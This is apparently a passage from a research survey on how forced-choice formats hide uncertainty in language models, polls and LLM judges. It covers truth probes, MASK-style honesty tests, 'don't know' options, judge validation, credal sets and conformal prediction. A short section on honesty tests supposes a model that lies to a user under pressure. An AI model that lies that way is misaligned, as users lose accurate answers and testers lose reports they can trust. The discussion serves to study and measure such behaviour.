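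Asking the models directly had a different weakness, because they tended to overuse one label when given a multiple-choice question about each statement. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, answered "false" too often.

### A probe with three labels

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL, combines three classifiers. Each separates one kind of statement (true, false or "neither") from the rest. A final step turns their scores into three probabilities that add up to one.

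The probe also changes where to look. Earlier probes usually read the activations at the last token of a statement. But "The city of Riga is in" is not yet true or false, and becomes so only when the country appears. For each of the three classifiers, training works roughly as follows:

1. A first classifier looks at all the tokens in each statement and learns which ones best distinguish, say, true statements from the rest.
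2. The highest-scoring tokens become positive examples, but only if they belong to the part that settles whether the statement is true, such as "Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples.
3. A second classifier learns from these relabelled tokens.

This probe kept its accuracy on whole statements, and it transferred to new subjects better than the others. A simpler three-label probe did about as well on the last token but lost accuracy on whole statements.

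A probe could pick up a pattern that the model never uses, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also changed the activations. They gave a model an unfinished statement, pushed its activations along the "true" direction, and measured whether this affected the probability of the right ending more than that of a random ending of the same length. The effect was 0.44 on a standardised scale for sAwMIL and 0.16 for the simplest two-label probe. Another two-label probe scored 0.41 even though it classified statements poorly, so a direction can influence what a model writes without reliably indicating what the model treats as true.

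If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, the "true" and "false" directions would have a cosine similarity of −1. In the experiments they were less opposed than that, and of the two three-label probes, the better one had the less opposed directions. This is good evidence against a single line, but the result could arise without a special way of representing falsehood. The "true" classifier has to separate true statements both from false ones and from statements about invented things, so if the three kinds of statement formed equally distant clusters, the directions would have a similarity of −0.5. The models' activations may simply differ for names that were not in their training data.

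### What "neither" leaves out

An invented city is an extreme case because the model has no information about it, whereas in the rash example it has information about all four drugs and lacks only the dates in the chart. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented names need to be compared with facts that are ambiguous, unknown or dependent on context. A probe that detects strange names might not respond to ordinary doubt.

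The training labels are also a problem because they come from databases, not from the model. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that had never learned where Bissau is would have no belief about it. Training on such statements teaches the probe to report "false" when the right label for that model would be "neither". The experiments covered only short English statements about two things, and only models of up to about 14 billion parameters. Probes also need access to activations, which companies do not usually provide for closed models.

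If a three-label probe did respond to ordinary doubt, it could recover much of what a forced choice leaves out. A tester could run it on four statements, one for each drug. With high thresholds, the results should look like this:

| Belief state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Two-way | Neither | Neither | False | False |
| Exclusion only | False | Neither | Neither | Neither |

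The three belief states would all look different, but the leaning respondent's preference for A would be lost, as it is under elimination scoring with a strict cutoff. A two-label probe could not produce this table because it would have to label every statement true or false. Nobody in these studies tried a probe on a set of rival answers.

### Honesty tests

In some honesty tests, an answer counts as a lie when it contradicts a belief the tester has elicited separately, so a model that repeats a myth it believes is mistaken but honest. Ren and colleagues designed MASK, a 2025 benchmark, to separate honesty from accuracy. Smolin and Wilder point out that it relies on the assumption that models have beliefs a tester can elicit. Their results support that assumption for strong models and yes/no questions.

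With more than two options, a forced choice can make an honest model look dishonest. Suppose the exclusion-only respondent has to name one drug and says B. Later, under pressure from a user, it says C. The answers conflict, but it never believed B was more likely than C. Asking several times and requiring the same answer helps only partly. If the respondent picks at random from B, C and D, three answers will still agree one time in nine. If it always picks the first option it has not ruled out, they will agree every time unless the tester shuffles the list.

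Setting aside cases with no stable answer creates the opposite problem. Suppose the same respondent says under pressure that A caused the rash, though it is 99% sure that A did not. A tester who had recorded "no stable belief" because the earlier answers varied between B, C and D would miss a clear lie. To catch it, the tester has to ask how likely each drug is to have caused the rash and compare the later statement with the figure for that drug.

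Even then, the wording of the question matters. Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 41% of Li and colleagues' pairs. A test that measured belief with one wording and honesty with the other could classify this inconsistency as deception. Measuring belief with several wordings would reduce that risk.

A model's belief can also change between the two measurements. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two everyday options was better for a person. The stated probability differed by 50 to 72 points depending on which option an independent adviser had recommended after reviewing the person's circumstances. Labelling one option as the status quo changed it by about 3 points or less when the prompt said that the label was random. Both responses are reasonable. So if a prompt meant to induce lying also contains real evidence, a changed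 answer may be honest.

Asking a model for its belief again in the same conversation could reveal a change of mind, but a lying model might repeat the lie. A probe has an advantage here because it does not rely on the model's reply. But a two-label probe would still attribute a belief to a model that had none, so it could misclassify a guess as a lie.

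## Surveys, human raters and model judges

Pollsters face the same difficulty as the designers of honesty tests, because a person with no view on an issue can still pick an answer. Opinion questions have no answer key, so pollsters cannot identify guesses by grading the answers. Survey researchers have instead asked the same people the same question again, or offered some respondents a "don't know" option and compared the results.

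### Whether surveys create opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed, reports that answers two years apart had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5. Converse doubted that people had changed their minds, because the overall split of opinion barely moved and the converts in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers four years apart also typically matched as well as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind would normally add up over time.

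Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else picks at random. On a question with two sides, half of the guessers will change sides between surveys, so if 20% of people change sides, 40% must be guessing. The model can be tested, because anyone who changed sides between the first two surveys must be a guesser, and that group's second and third answers should therefore be uncorrelated. The model predicted the correlations almost perfectly on one question about power and housing, and came close on the others. On the most extreme reading, up to 80% of people had no real position on some issues.

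Christopher Achen reanalysed the data in 1975 and concluded that the inconsistent answers were mainly due to the survey questions, since a person with a stable view may answer a crude question differently on different days. Smith argues that real opinions shade gradually into non-opinions, which the model obscures by sorting people into two groups. Someone who leans only slightly to one side would change answers almost as often as someone with no view, so inconsistency alone can't distinguish a weak belief from no belief.

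Smith reports that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share of people giving that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment that asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know when the option wasn't offered, compared with 22.4% when it was. This suggests that a survey without the option records many opinions that its format produced.

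Smith also compares opinions with knowledge. In one Gallup poll, 96% of people had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but 25% did not know whether the budget was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can reasonably want a balanced budget without knowing the current figures.

### The case for leaving out "don't know"

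When a survey offers a "don't know" option and more people choose it, the extra answers may come from people who have no opinion, or from people who could work out an opinion but choose "don't know" to save effort, which survey researchers call *satisficing*. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) examined both possibilities with nine experiments in three household surveys.

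People with the least education were the most likely to choose the option. That fits either explanation, since they may know less about the issues or may find the questions more tiring. The quality of the remaining answers is better evidence, because it should have risen if the option had mainly removed guesses. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, summarise the finding as a loss of usable answers with no gain in quality. This is the best evidence from human respondents for forced choice, and many survey organisations now leave the option out. A "don't know" option can also let people avoid admitting an unpopular view, as Adam Berinsky found in 2004 on questions about racial integration.

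The interviews behind the 2002 paper took place around 1990, face to face or by telephone. Elkjær and Wlezien repeated the comparison online with 4,810 Americans, who said whether they supported or opposed each of eight policies. Half of them saw a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions, but people without the option skipped only 10 of 19,240. People with the option gave no opinion 2,868 times, or 15%. Letting people skip questions therefore did not have the same effect as listing "don't know" as an answer. Similarly, models answered "none" more often when testers listed it as an answer than when they only mentioned it in the instructions.

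The effect was largest for the federal estate tax, a tax on inherited wealth that many people know little about. A majority supported repeal when the survey didn't offer a "don't know" option, but when it did, 38.5% chose that option, more than chose either side. Among people who gave an opinion, the balance between the two sides moved by only about 1 percentage point on average across the eight policies, which could be chance. Forcing a choice would usually make little difference to a pollster who only wants to know which side is ahead.

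Elkjær and Wlezien looked separately at the 18% of people who got at most one of five factual questions about politics right. This group split almost evenly over whether to keep the estate tax when there was no "don't know" option, but when there was one, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Forced guesses had apparently pulled the figure towards 50%. On abortion and an infrastructure bill, adding the option reversed which of the best- and worst-informed groups seemed more supportive. But on three of the eight policies, the worst-informed group's answers did not shift in the expected direction, possibly because people without an opinion answer based on whatever consideration comes to mind, which need not split them evenly.

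People who were offered "don't know" and didn't choose it were also surer of their answers than people who weren't offered it. The difference was small on the minimum wage and large on the estate tax, as you would expect if unsure people had chosen "don't know". Later in the survey, the two groups swapped formats for three of the questions. One participant who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and then had to choose an answer wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

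The two views therefore seem to apply to different questions. The option mainly loses answers on familiar issues, where most people have an opinion or can easily form one, but it removes a good deal of noise on obscure ones. Both effects may occur in models too, since the "insufficient information" option in *MuSeToM* removed right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Giving opinion questionnaires to models

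Researchers also use questionnaires to study the values that language models express. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, review how forced choice affects the results and conclude that the direction of the distortion is disputed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that once they corrected for the order and labels of the options, models' survey answers were close to random. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings grew stronger when models no longer had to choose from a closed list. Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers in both closed and open formats. *CDEval*, which presents a set of cultural dilemmas, examined six of GPT-4's free-text answers and judged five balanced, with no clear preference.

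The first two findings are both compatible with forced choice hiding a preference, although Didenko and colleagues treat them as opposites. A model could have a leaning that shows in free text but still choose near-random letters on a survey. The CDEval check suggests that forced choice can also record a preference where free text shows none, although six answers are very few. The studies used different models and questions, so the effect of forced choice may not have a single direction.

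The two formats can also produce unrelated results. Didenko and colleagues describe a study called STONIC, which compared how models ranked ten basic values on a questionnaire with the values they expressed when completing everyday situations in free text. Across 14 model configurations, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.04. The questionnaire results therefore barely predicted the values the same model expressed in free text, though this doesn't establish which format is closer to the model's dispositions.

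One advantage of forced choice over the usual scale from "disagree" to "agree" is that a respondent who has to choose between two opposing statements cannot agree with both. Many questionnaires include statements that point in opposite directions, so a person who agrees with one kind should disagree with the other. Didenko and colleagues report that Meyer and colleagues gave 29 such questionnaires to 56 models. Agreement with the two kinds of statement had a correlation of −0.69 to −0.82 in people but +0.61 to +0.81 in models, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite.

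But a forced pair allows another bias, a tendency to favour the first or the second option. GYROval has 224 items, each a scenario with two acceptable courses of action that reflect opposing values, such as obedience and personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its answers on one side. Didenko and colleagues could identify that side from the wording in 141 items, and in 129 of those it was the second option. A model that always chose the second option would score 91% on these items without considering the content. The main test never reversed the order. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but its surviving records do not show how many items or models it included.

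Scores on GYROval could move by more than a fifth of the scale, but the ranking of the 20 models stayed fairly stable across topics and roles. Didenko and colleagues also tested 11 of the models in Russian and at a second sampling temperature, and found their ranking fairly stable. A stable ranking is useful for comparing models on this test, but it is weaker evidence that the models have stable values, because a steady preference for the second option would also keep a ranking stable.

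Different beliefs can produce the same average score. A model that scores 50% might firmly prefer obedience in half of the scenarios and freedom in the other half, or it might have no preference in any of them. Didenko and colleagues asked each question at least 30 times, but at temperature zero a model nearly always gives the same answer, so even an arbitrary choice would look like a firm preference.

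### Rating the judges

Developers often have one language model, called a judge, rate the output of another for qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity. To check the judge, they ask several people to rate a sample, combine the human ratings of each item into a single "gold" label, and count how often the judge agrees. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this method can select the wrong judge when more than one rating is reasonable. A comment might be toxic on one reading of the instructions and only rude on another, but a rater given a forced-choice question must pick one label.

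Their alternative is the *response set*, which contains every option that the rater considers reasonable. For a yes/no question the possible sets are "yes" alone, "no" alone, and both. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes how response sets turn into forced choices with the equation

*O* = *Fθ*.

Here *θ* lists how common each response set is for one item, *F* gives the probability of picking each option from each set, and *O* lists how common each forced answer is. The full model also includes a term for careless mistakes. If *f* is the chance that a rater who finds both answers reasonable says "yes", the share of "yes" answers is

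*O*<sub>yes</sub> = *θ*<sub>only yes</sub> + *f* × *θ*<sub>both</sub>.

Suppose people and two model judges rate whether a comment is toxic. Each model judge answers many times, so its answers also form a distribution. The figures are invented.

| Rater | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both reasonable | *f* | Forced "yes" | Accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1/4 | 40% | 70% |
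| Judge 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 3/4 | 60% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% | Not needed | 40% | 40% |

Judge 1 rates the same answers as reasonable as the human raters do, but its forced answers differ when both options are reasonable. By majority vote, the human label for the comment is "not toxic" and Judge 1's is "toxic". Judge 2 never rates both options as reasonable, yet its forced answers match the human ones exactly, so a developer who selects for agreement would choose Judge 2. This is the wrong choice if the developer wants to remove any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, because the comment would be removed under the human raters' or Judge 1's ratings but kept under Judge 2's.

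Collecting more forced answers would not solve the problem, because many different values of *θ* produce the same *O*. Even a developer who knew that people who find both answers reasonable say "yes" a quarter of the time could infer only that such people make up between 0 and 80% of the total. The developer would still need to know what share of people answered "no" but would also have accepted "yes". In the example, that share is 30%, half of the 60% who said "no". Adding it to the 40% who said "yes" gives the 70% in the last column.

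### How much the choice of judge suffers

Guerdan and colleagues tested the argument on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. The judges they selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those they selected by response sets. They measured performance at filtering content, where a judge should allow and block the same items as people would, and at estimating how common a property is, such as the share of replies that are toxic.

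In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers gave each judge every item ten times in each of the two formats. On a task about whether summaries were fluent, judges that had answered "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the judge. One measure of forced-choice agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first on this task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

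The experiment's evidence about people is weaker, because the existing datasets contained only forced answers and Guerdan and colleagues did not know which response sets people would have given. They tried a range of assumptions based on what they had found among the judges. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models settle doubtful cases in very different ways and that this can mislead a developer, but it does not measure how often people and judges differ in practice. The 31% is also a maximum. In the earlier version, the best forced-choice measure compared whole distributions of answers instead of the most common one. It did nearly as well as response sets until about 20 to 30% of the people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, forced-choice agreement still picked the best judge.

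The equation also assumes that everyone with the same response set for an item is equally likely to pick a given option from it. But cautious raters might say "toxic" whenever they are in doubt while others say "not toxic", and a single *f* would then be only an average.

Guerdan and colleagues first recommend keeping forced choice. The instructions can specify which answer to give when both are reasonable, or a "maybe" option can be added to mean that both are. Where this is impractical, they recommend collecting response sets. A developer who already has a large set of forced answers can have people rate a small sample in both formats and use the paired ratings to correct the rest. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as response sets for every item. People may find response sets more tiring to give, which would raise the cost.

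### Reviews that return only "safe" or "unsafe"

Developers also use judges to check whether a model's replies break safety rules, often with "safe" and "unsafe" as the only verdicts. The toxicity ratings in Guerdan and colleagues' work are similar, but the team did not collect human response sets for safety reviews, so what follows is inference.

In a hypothetical red-teaming exercise, testers try to provoke a model into harmful replies. Of 1,000 replies, 50 are clearly unsafe, 850 are clearly safe, and the rules could reasonably support either verdict on the other 100. The measured failure rate is 6% if the judge labels 10 of the doubtful replies unsafe, and 14% if it labels 90 of them unsafe. If a company changed judges between two versions of its model, the measured rate could more than double even if both versions gave the same replies. Two companies' published rates could differ for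 the same reason.

Tuning the judge to match human verdicts might not help. The judge could learn to reproduce how people settle doubtful cases without getting better at identifying which cases are doubtful, and what it learned might not carry over to new kinds of reply.

Stating a tie-break rule is probably the easiest remedy. If the developer instructed both judges to answer "unsafe" whenever a reasonable reviewer could, both should report 15%. This may be enough for a filter where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. The developer would have to check that the judges follow the instruction, and the verdicts would still not separate the 50 clear cases from the 100 doubtful ones.

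The developer needs a third verdict to send only the doubtful replies to a person, and a required verdict field has to include it. "Unclear" would be a poor name because it covers both replies on the borderline of the rules and replies the judge can't assess with part of the conversation missing. A person can settle the first kind by interpreting the rules, but the second needs more information, so two separate values would distinguish them. The survey research is a reason to test these values on clear cases too, since a judge might use them to avoid difficult work or might overuse them, as Qwen3 8B did in CLAIMDB.

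A developer with access to a judge's token probabilities can also keep more than the top verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average of a judge's distribution consistently worked better than its most likely rating. Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5. It gives both a 60% chance of a 4, with the remaining 40% on a 5 for the first answer and on a 1 for the second. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 2.8.

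With only two verdicts, the distribution is harder to interpret. A 50% probability of "unsafe" could mean that the judge finds both verdicts reasonable, or that it thinks only one is right and doesn't know which. A truth probe with two labels has the same limitation. Asking the judge separately whether "safe" would be a reasonable verdict and whether "unsafe" would be could distinguish the two cases. A judge that finds both reasonable should give "yes" a high probability on each question, and one that doesn't know which is right should give it about 50% on each.

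## Formats that allow several answers

A 50% probability also doesn't show whether the evidence is balanced or absent. Suppose a patient with a rash took only two drugs, A and B. One doctor knows of 1,000 similar patients, half of whom reacted to A and half to B. Another doctor has never heard of either drug. Both would report 0.5 for each drug, so their answers would be the same even if they gave a full probability distribution. Yet they should respond differently to new evidence. If the next such patient turns out to have reacted to A, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from past cases, raises the first doctor's figure for A to 0.5005 and the second doctor's to 0.67.

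Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, call the first doctor's state indifference and the second's ignorance. Imprecise probability theory, which has a long history, distinguishes the two by describing a belief state with a set of probability distributions, often called a *credal set* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). An answer's *lower probability* is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its *upper probability* is the largest. The first doctor might report a range of 0.47 to 0.53 for drug A, and the second 0.1 to 0.9.

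Instead of using a set, the second doctor could spread probability evenly over every possible rate of reactions to A, from 0 to 1. That is a very detailed opinion for someone who knows nothing, which is one argument for using a set. But the endpoints of a set can be arbitrary too, since the doctor has no particular reason to say 0.1 rather than 0.2.

### Interval dominance

A set of distributions can also determine which answers to report. The *interval-dominance* rule keeps every answer whose upper probability is at least the largest lower probability:

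upper(*a*) ≥ max<sub>b</sub> lower(*b*).

Here are three predictors' probabilities for three drugs.

| Drug | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Lower | Upper | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | No |

The largest lower probability is 0.35, for A. The rule drops C because C's probability is at most 0.15, which is below 0.35. It keeps B, whose probability can be as high as 0.55, and so returns "A or B". Averaging the predictors would give A 0.48, B 0.40 and C 0.12, and a forced choice would then record only A.

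The rule responds to disagreement between predictors, not to doubt within each one. If all three had assigned probabilities of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12, each answer's lower and upper probabilities would be equal and the rule would return A alone. It would also return A alone if all of them were in the two-way state, with 0.49 on A and 0.47 on B. To record that state, a tester has to keep the probabilities as well as the set.

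The rule is also cautious. Suppose one predictor gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both predictors rank A first, but B stays in the set because its highest probability, 0.38, is above A's lowest, 0.36. Adding predictors can only widen the intervals, so the set can grow but never shrink.

### Credal language models

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, applied this rule to three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained five adapters to serve as the predictors. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The adapters learned from different samples of the same data, with different training settings. The model "commits" when exactly one answer remains.

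The table shows the results on two sets of 500 four-option science questions. All the figures are percentages except the set size.

| Test and model | Committed | Right when committed | Set contains right answer | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 1.29 |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma 2 9B | 86.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 1.30 |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 90.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 1.17 |
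| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.4 | 90.5 | 88.8 | 1.50 |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 1.20 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 7B | 89.2 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 1.14 |

The models therefore committed to an answer on 73 to 91% of questions. Their accuracy on those questions was 89 to 98% according to the paper's summary, a slightly wider range than the one in the table.

The sets are small on average mainly because most contain a single answer. When a model did not commit to one answer, its set contained 2.3 to 3.2 options on average, based on the published figures, and included the right answer 84 to 98% of the time. Random sets of the same sizes would include it 58 to 80% of the time. The weakest result was Llama's on ARC-Challenge, at 84% against 72% for random sets, so some of these narrowed answers ruled out little.

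Most of the accuracy seems to come from having five adapters. Manchingal and colleagues also averaged the adapters' probabilities and answered only the questions with the least uncertain averages, at the same rate as the rule. Accuracy was between 1.7 points lower and 0.2 points higher than with the rule. The rule adds a way to decide when to commit, and how many options to return otherwise, without a tuned threshold. When the researchers corrupted the supporting fact supplied with each OpenBookQA question, commitment appropriately fell from 87–92% to 65–71%, and the average set grew from at most 1.24 options to between 1.77 and 2.21.

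The method requires access to a model's weights, about an hour of GPU time to train each adapter, and five runs of the model for every question. Free-text answers take more computation. The system took 12 to 24 seconds per question on a conversational test, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for a common method that samples 16 answers from one model. The five adapters also share a base model, so they can all make the same mistake. On ARC-Challenge, 7 to 10% of the answers the models committed to were wrong.

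### Asking for lower and upper probabilities

Prompting takes less compute and works with closed models. Yang and colleagues prompted the model for two numbers per answer, the lowest plausible probability and the highest defensible one. If the lower probabilities added up to more than 1, software repeated the request. Overall uncertainty was 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. For two drugs with lower probabilities of 0.47 each, that is 0.06, and with 0.1 each it is 0.8.

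The researchers tested whether the intervals measured missing knowledge by having GPT-5-mini work out a hidden rule for scrambling letters from examples. They added noise by randomly putting some letters in lower case. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its intervals narrowed, but the uncertainty implied by an ordinary confidence score stayed high. More noise raised that uncertainty but barely changed the intervals. The theory predicts this separation between missing knowledge and noise, though the task was very artificial.

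The benefit on real questions depended on the model. Yang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. Intervals beat an ordinary confidence score by 4 to 5 points on all three tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two methods were within about 1 point of each other for GPT-5.

The same study included a format close to reporting exclusions. The model rated how possible each answer was from 0 to 1, and at least one answer had to get a 1. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so the exclusion-only respondent could give A almost 0 and each of B, C and D a 1. "None of the above" could get a high rating without lowering the others. This format detected errors about as well as intervals on MMLU-Pro but less well on the other two tests. Nobody checked whether the answers with ratings near zero were wrong, which a tester interested in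 exclusions would need to know.

Rewarding honest intervals is harder than rewarding honest probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, cite proofs that deterministic scoring rules cannot reward honest reports of sets of beliefs the way rules like Brier's do for single distributions, and propose a way round the problem. Until testers use something like it, they may not be able to tell whether a model that always reports wide intervals is ignorant or just hedges by habit.

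### Conformal prediction

Neither adapters nor prompts guarantee how often a set will contain the right answer. *Conformal prediction* does, by using questions with known answers to choose a cutoff. A simple version for multiple choice has three steps:

1. Ask the model *n* questions and record the probability it gives to each right answer.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate *α*, and set the cutoff so that at least (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) of those probabilities reach it. With 99 questions and a 10% error rate, that means 90 of the 99.
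3. For each new question, return every option whose probability reaches the cutoff.

If the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the sets will then be larger.

The guarantee does not apply to each question separately. Suppose the cutoff is 0.30 and the respondents' beliefs about the rash are accurate.

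| Belief state | Set returned | Chance that it contains the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning | A | 49% |
| Two-way | A, B | 96% |
| Exclusion only | B, C, D | 99% |
| Knows nothing (0.25 each) | Empty | 0% |

The leaning respondent's set looks like a confident answer but is wrong half the time. Suppose such cases make up 100 of 1,000 questions, and the sets for the other 900 are right 95% of the time. Overall coverage is still about 90%. The empty set is just as misleading because it looks like a claim that no listed drug was responsible. Other versions add options until their total probability reaches a cutoff, which would help both respondents, but they still guarantee coverage only on average.

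Researchers have adapted the method to free text. Manchingal and colleagues describe *Conformal Language Modeling*, a 2024 study by Quach and colleagues that calibrates how a system samples and rejects answers so that the final set has guaranteed coverage. Manchingal's team warns against relying on such guarantees when the questions change. Their own sets were not conformal, but they illustrate the risk. The sets contained the right answer 96 to 98% of the time on OpenBookQA, which the adapters had trained on, and 89 to 93% of the time on ARC-Challenge, which was new to them.

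### Coarser answers

A respondent can also give a set of answers by naming something broader, such as a decade instead of a year. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (November 2026), Ellinger and Groh trained four models to do this. They asked each model 20 times for a famous person's date or place of birth or death and found the most precise answer that at least 16 of the replies supported. If the replies gave different days in 1879, for example, the model learned to answer "1879". If no answer had enough support, it learned to say it did not know. For other subjects, they tested at which level of detail a model could pick out the correct answer from 20 wrong alternatives.

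Their scoring rule rewards precision. A right date that leaves a span of *w* years earns

log(1000/*w*)/log(365,000),

which is 1 for an exact day, 0.54 for a year, 0.36 for a decade, 0.18 for a century and 0 for a millennium. A wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining earns 0. Suppose a model is 70% sure of the year, 95% sure of the decade and 99% sure of the century. It should expect 0.08 points for the year, 0.29 for the decade and 0.17 for the century, so the decade is the best answer.

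The table shows average scores on dates, multiplied by 100. The middle column gives the untrained model's scores when its more precise answers are reduced to one fixed level, such as the year. The researchers picked whichever level scored best on the test itself, so this is a demanding comparison.

| Model | Before training | Best fixed level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
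| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

Training helped every model on dates, but Gemma would have done better by giving only the year. On a separate set of questions, Gemma often gave wrong answers after training where it had previously abstained. Agreement among a model's replies shows what it tends to repeat, which can be a false belief.

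Coarser answers work only when the remaining possibilities have a common name. If A and B were both antibiotics and C and D were not, a respondent undecided between A and B could say "an antibiotic". If A was an antibiotic and B a painkiller, no convenient term would cover just those two. Ellinger and Groh did not score answers such as "either A or B", though they acknowledge that these can carry useful partial information.

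### Listing plausible answers

The most direct approach is to ask for every plausible answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on questions with more than one reading. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The researchers compared asking a model once for a full list with asking it for an answer 50 separate times. They scored the results by F1, which is high only if a list includes most of the right answers and few wrong ones. An answer counted as right only if the model could also give it when the question specified one reading, such as the 2016 film, so the scores measure how well a model reports what it knows.

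| Model | 50 separate answers | One list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.1 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.8 | 68.5 |

These figures come from only 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. Still, the stronger models seem able to list several answers when asked, which costs much less than making 50 requests. GPT-5.5's list was exactly right for 35% of the questions.

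Tang and colleagues improved the lists by checking each answer. The model rewrote the question so that the listed answer would be the only right one, then answered the new question several times. If it did not reliably give the same answer, the system removed that answer from the list. This mostly removed wrong answers, and it helped smaller models most. A false answer that the model consistently believes would still pass the check.

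They then used the length of the list to choose a response: abstain if it was empty, answer if it had one item, and ask the user what they meant if it had more. Asking makes sense when each item answers a different reading of the question. It would not help in the rash example, where the question is clear and the patient does not know which drug caused the rash.

### The price of a longer list

A list of every possible answer is always right, but it is usually useless. *Guessing as Compression* gives the example of guessing that "some country" will win the World Cup. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2022) describe a student named Latif who has been accepted by four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choices, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are natural guesses about Latif. "Not Yale" is a strange guess, although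 it is more likely to be true than "Yale". Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that people trade accuracy against informativeness when they guess.

These judgements match a scoring rule that gives one point if the list contains the right answer and subtracts a quarter of a point for every school on it.

| Guess | Probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.18 |
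| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Yale, Stanford or NYU | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Not Yale | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0 |

Listing all four schools now scores zero. A school is worth listing only if its probability is above 25%, the same cutoff as in elimination scoring with a penalty. If the deduction were 0.10 per school, listing all four would be best.

Philosophers disagree about the form of the trade-off. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper argues that Dorst and Mandelkern's version violates some plausible constraints on good guesses and proposes another. For a tester, the larger risk is a scoring rule that doesn't trade accuracy against specificity at all. In one of Ellinger and Groh's comparisons, any right answer beat an abstention or a wrong answer, and detail counted only when both answers were right. Generic replies such as "an author" won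 more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained.

Single guesses can also appear to contradict each other even when the belief behind them has not changed. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) describes a conflict between guesses on "which" questions and on yes/no questions. Both the leaning and two-way respondents should answer "A" when asked which drug caused the rash, but they should answer "no" when asked whether A caused it, because they give A a probability of only 0.49.

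### Reporting a belief and choosing an action

Users and programs usually have to act on one answer, but they can choose it after receiving a fuller report. A doctor can consider several answers before deciding what to do, and a program can receive several possible cities before passing one to a weather function.

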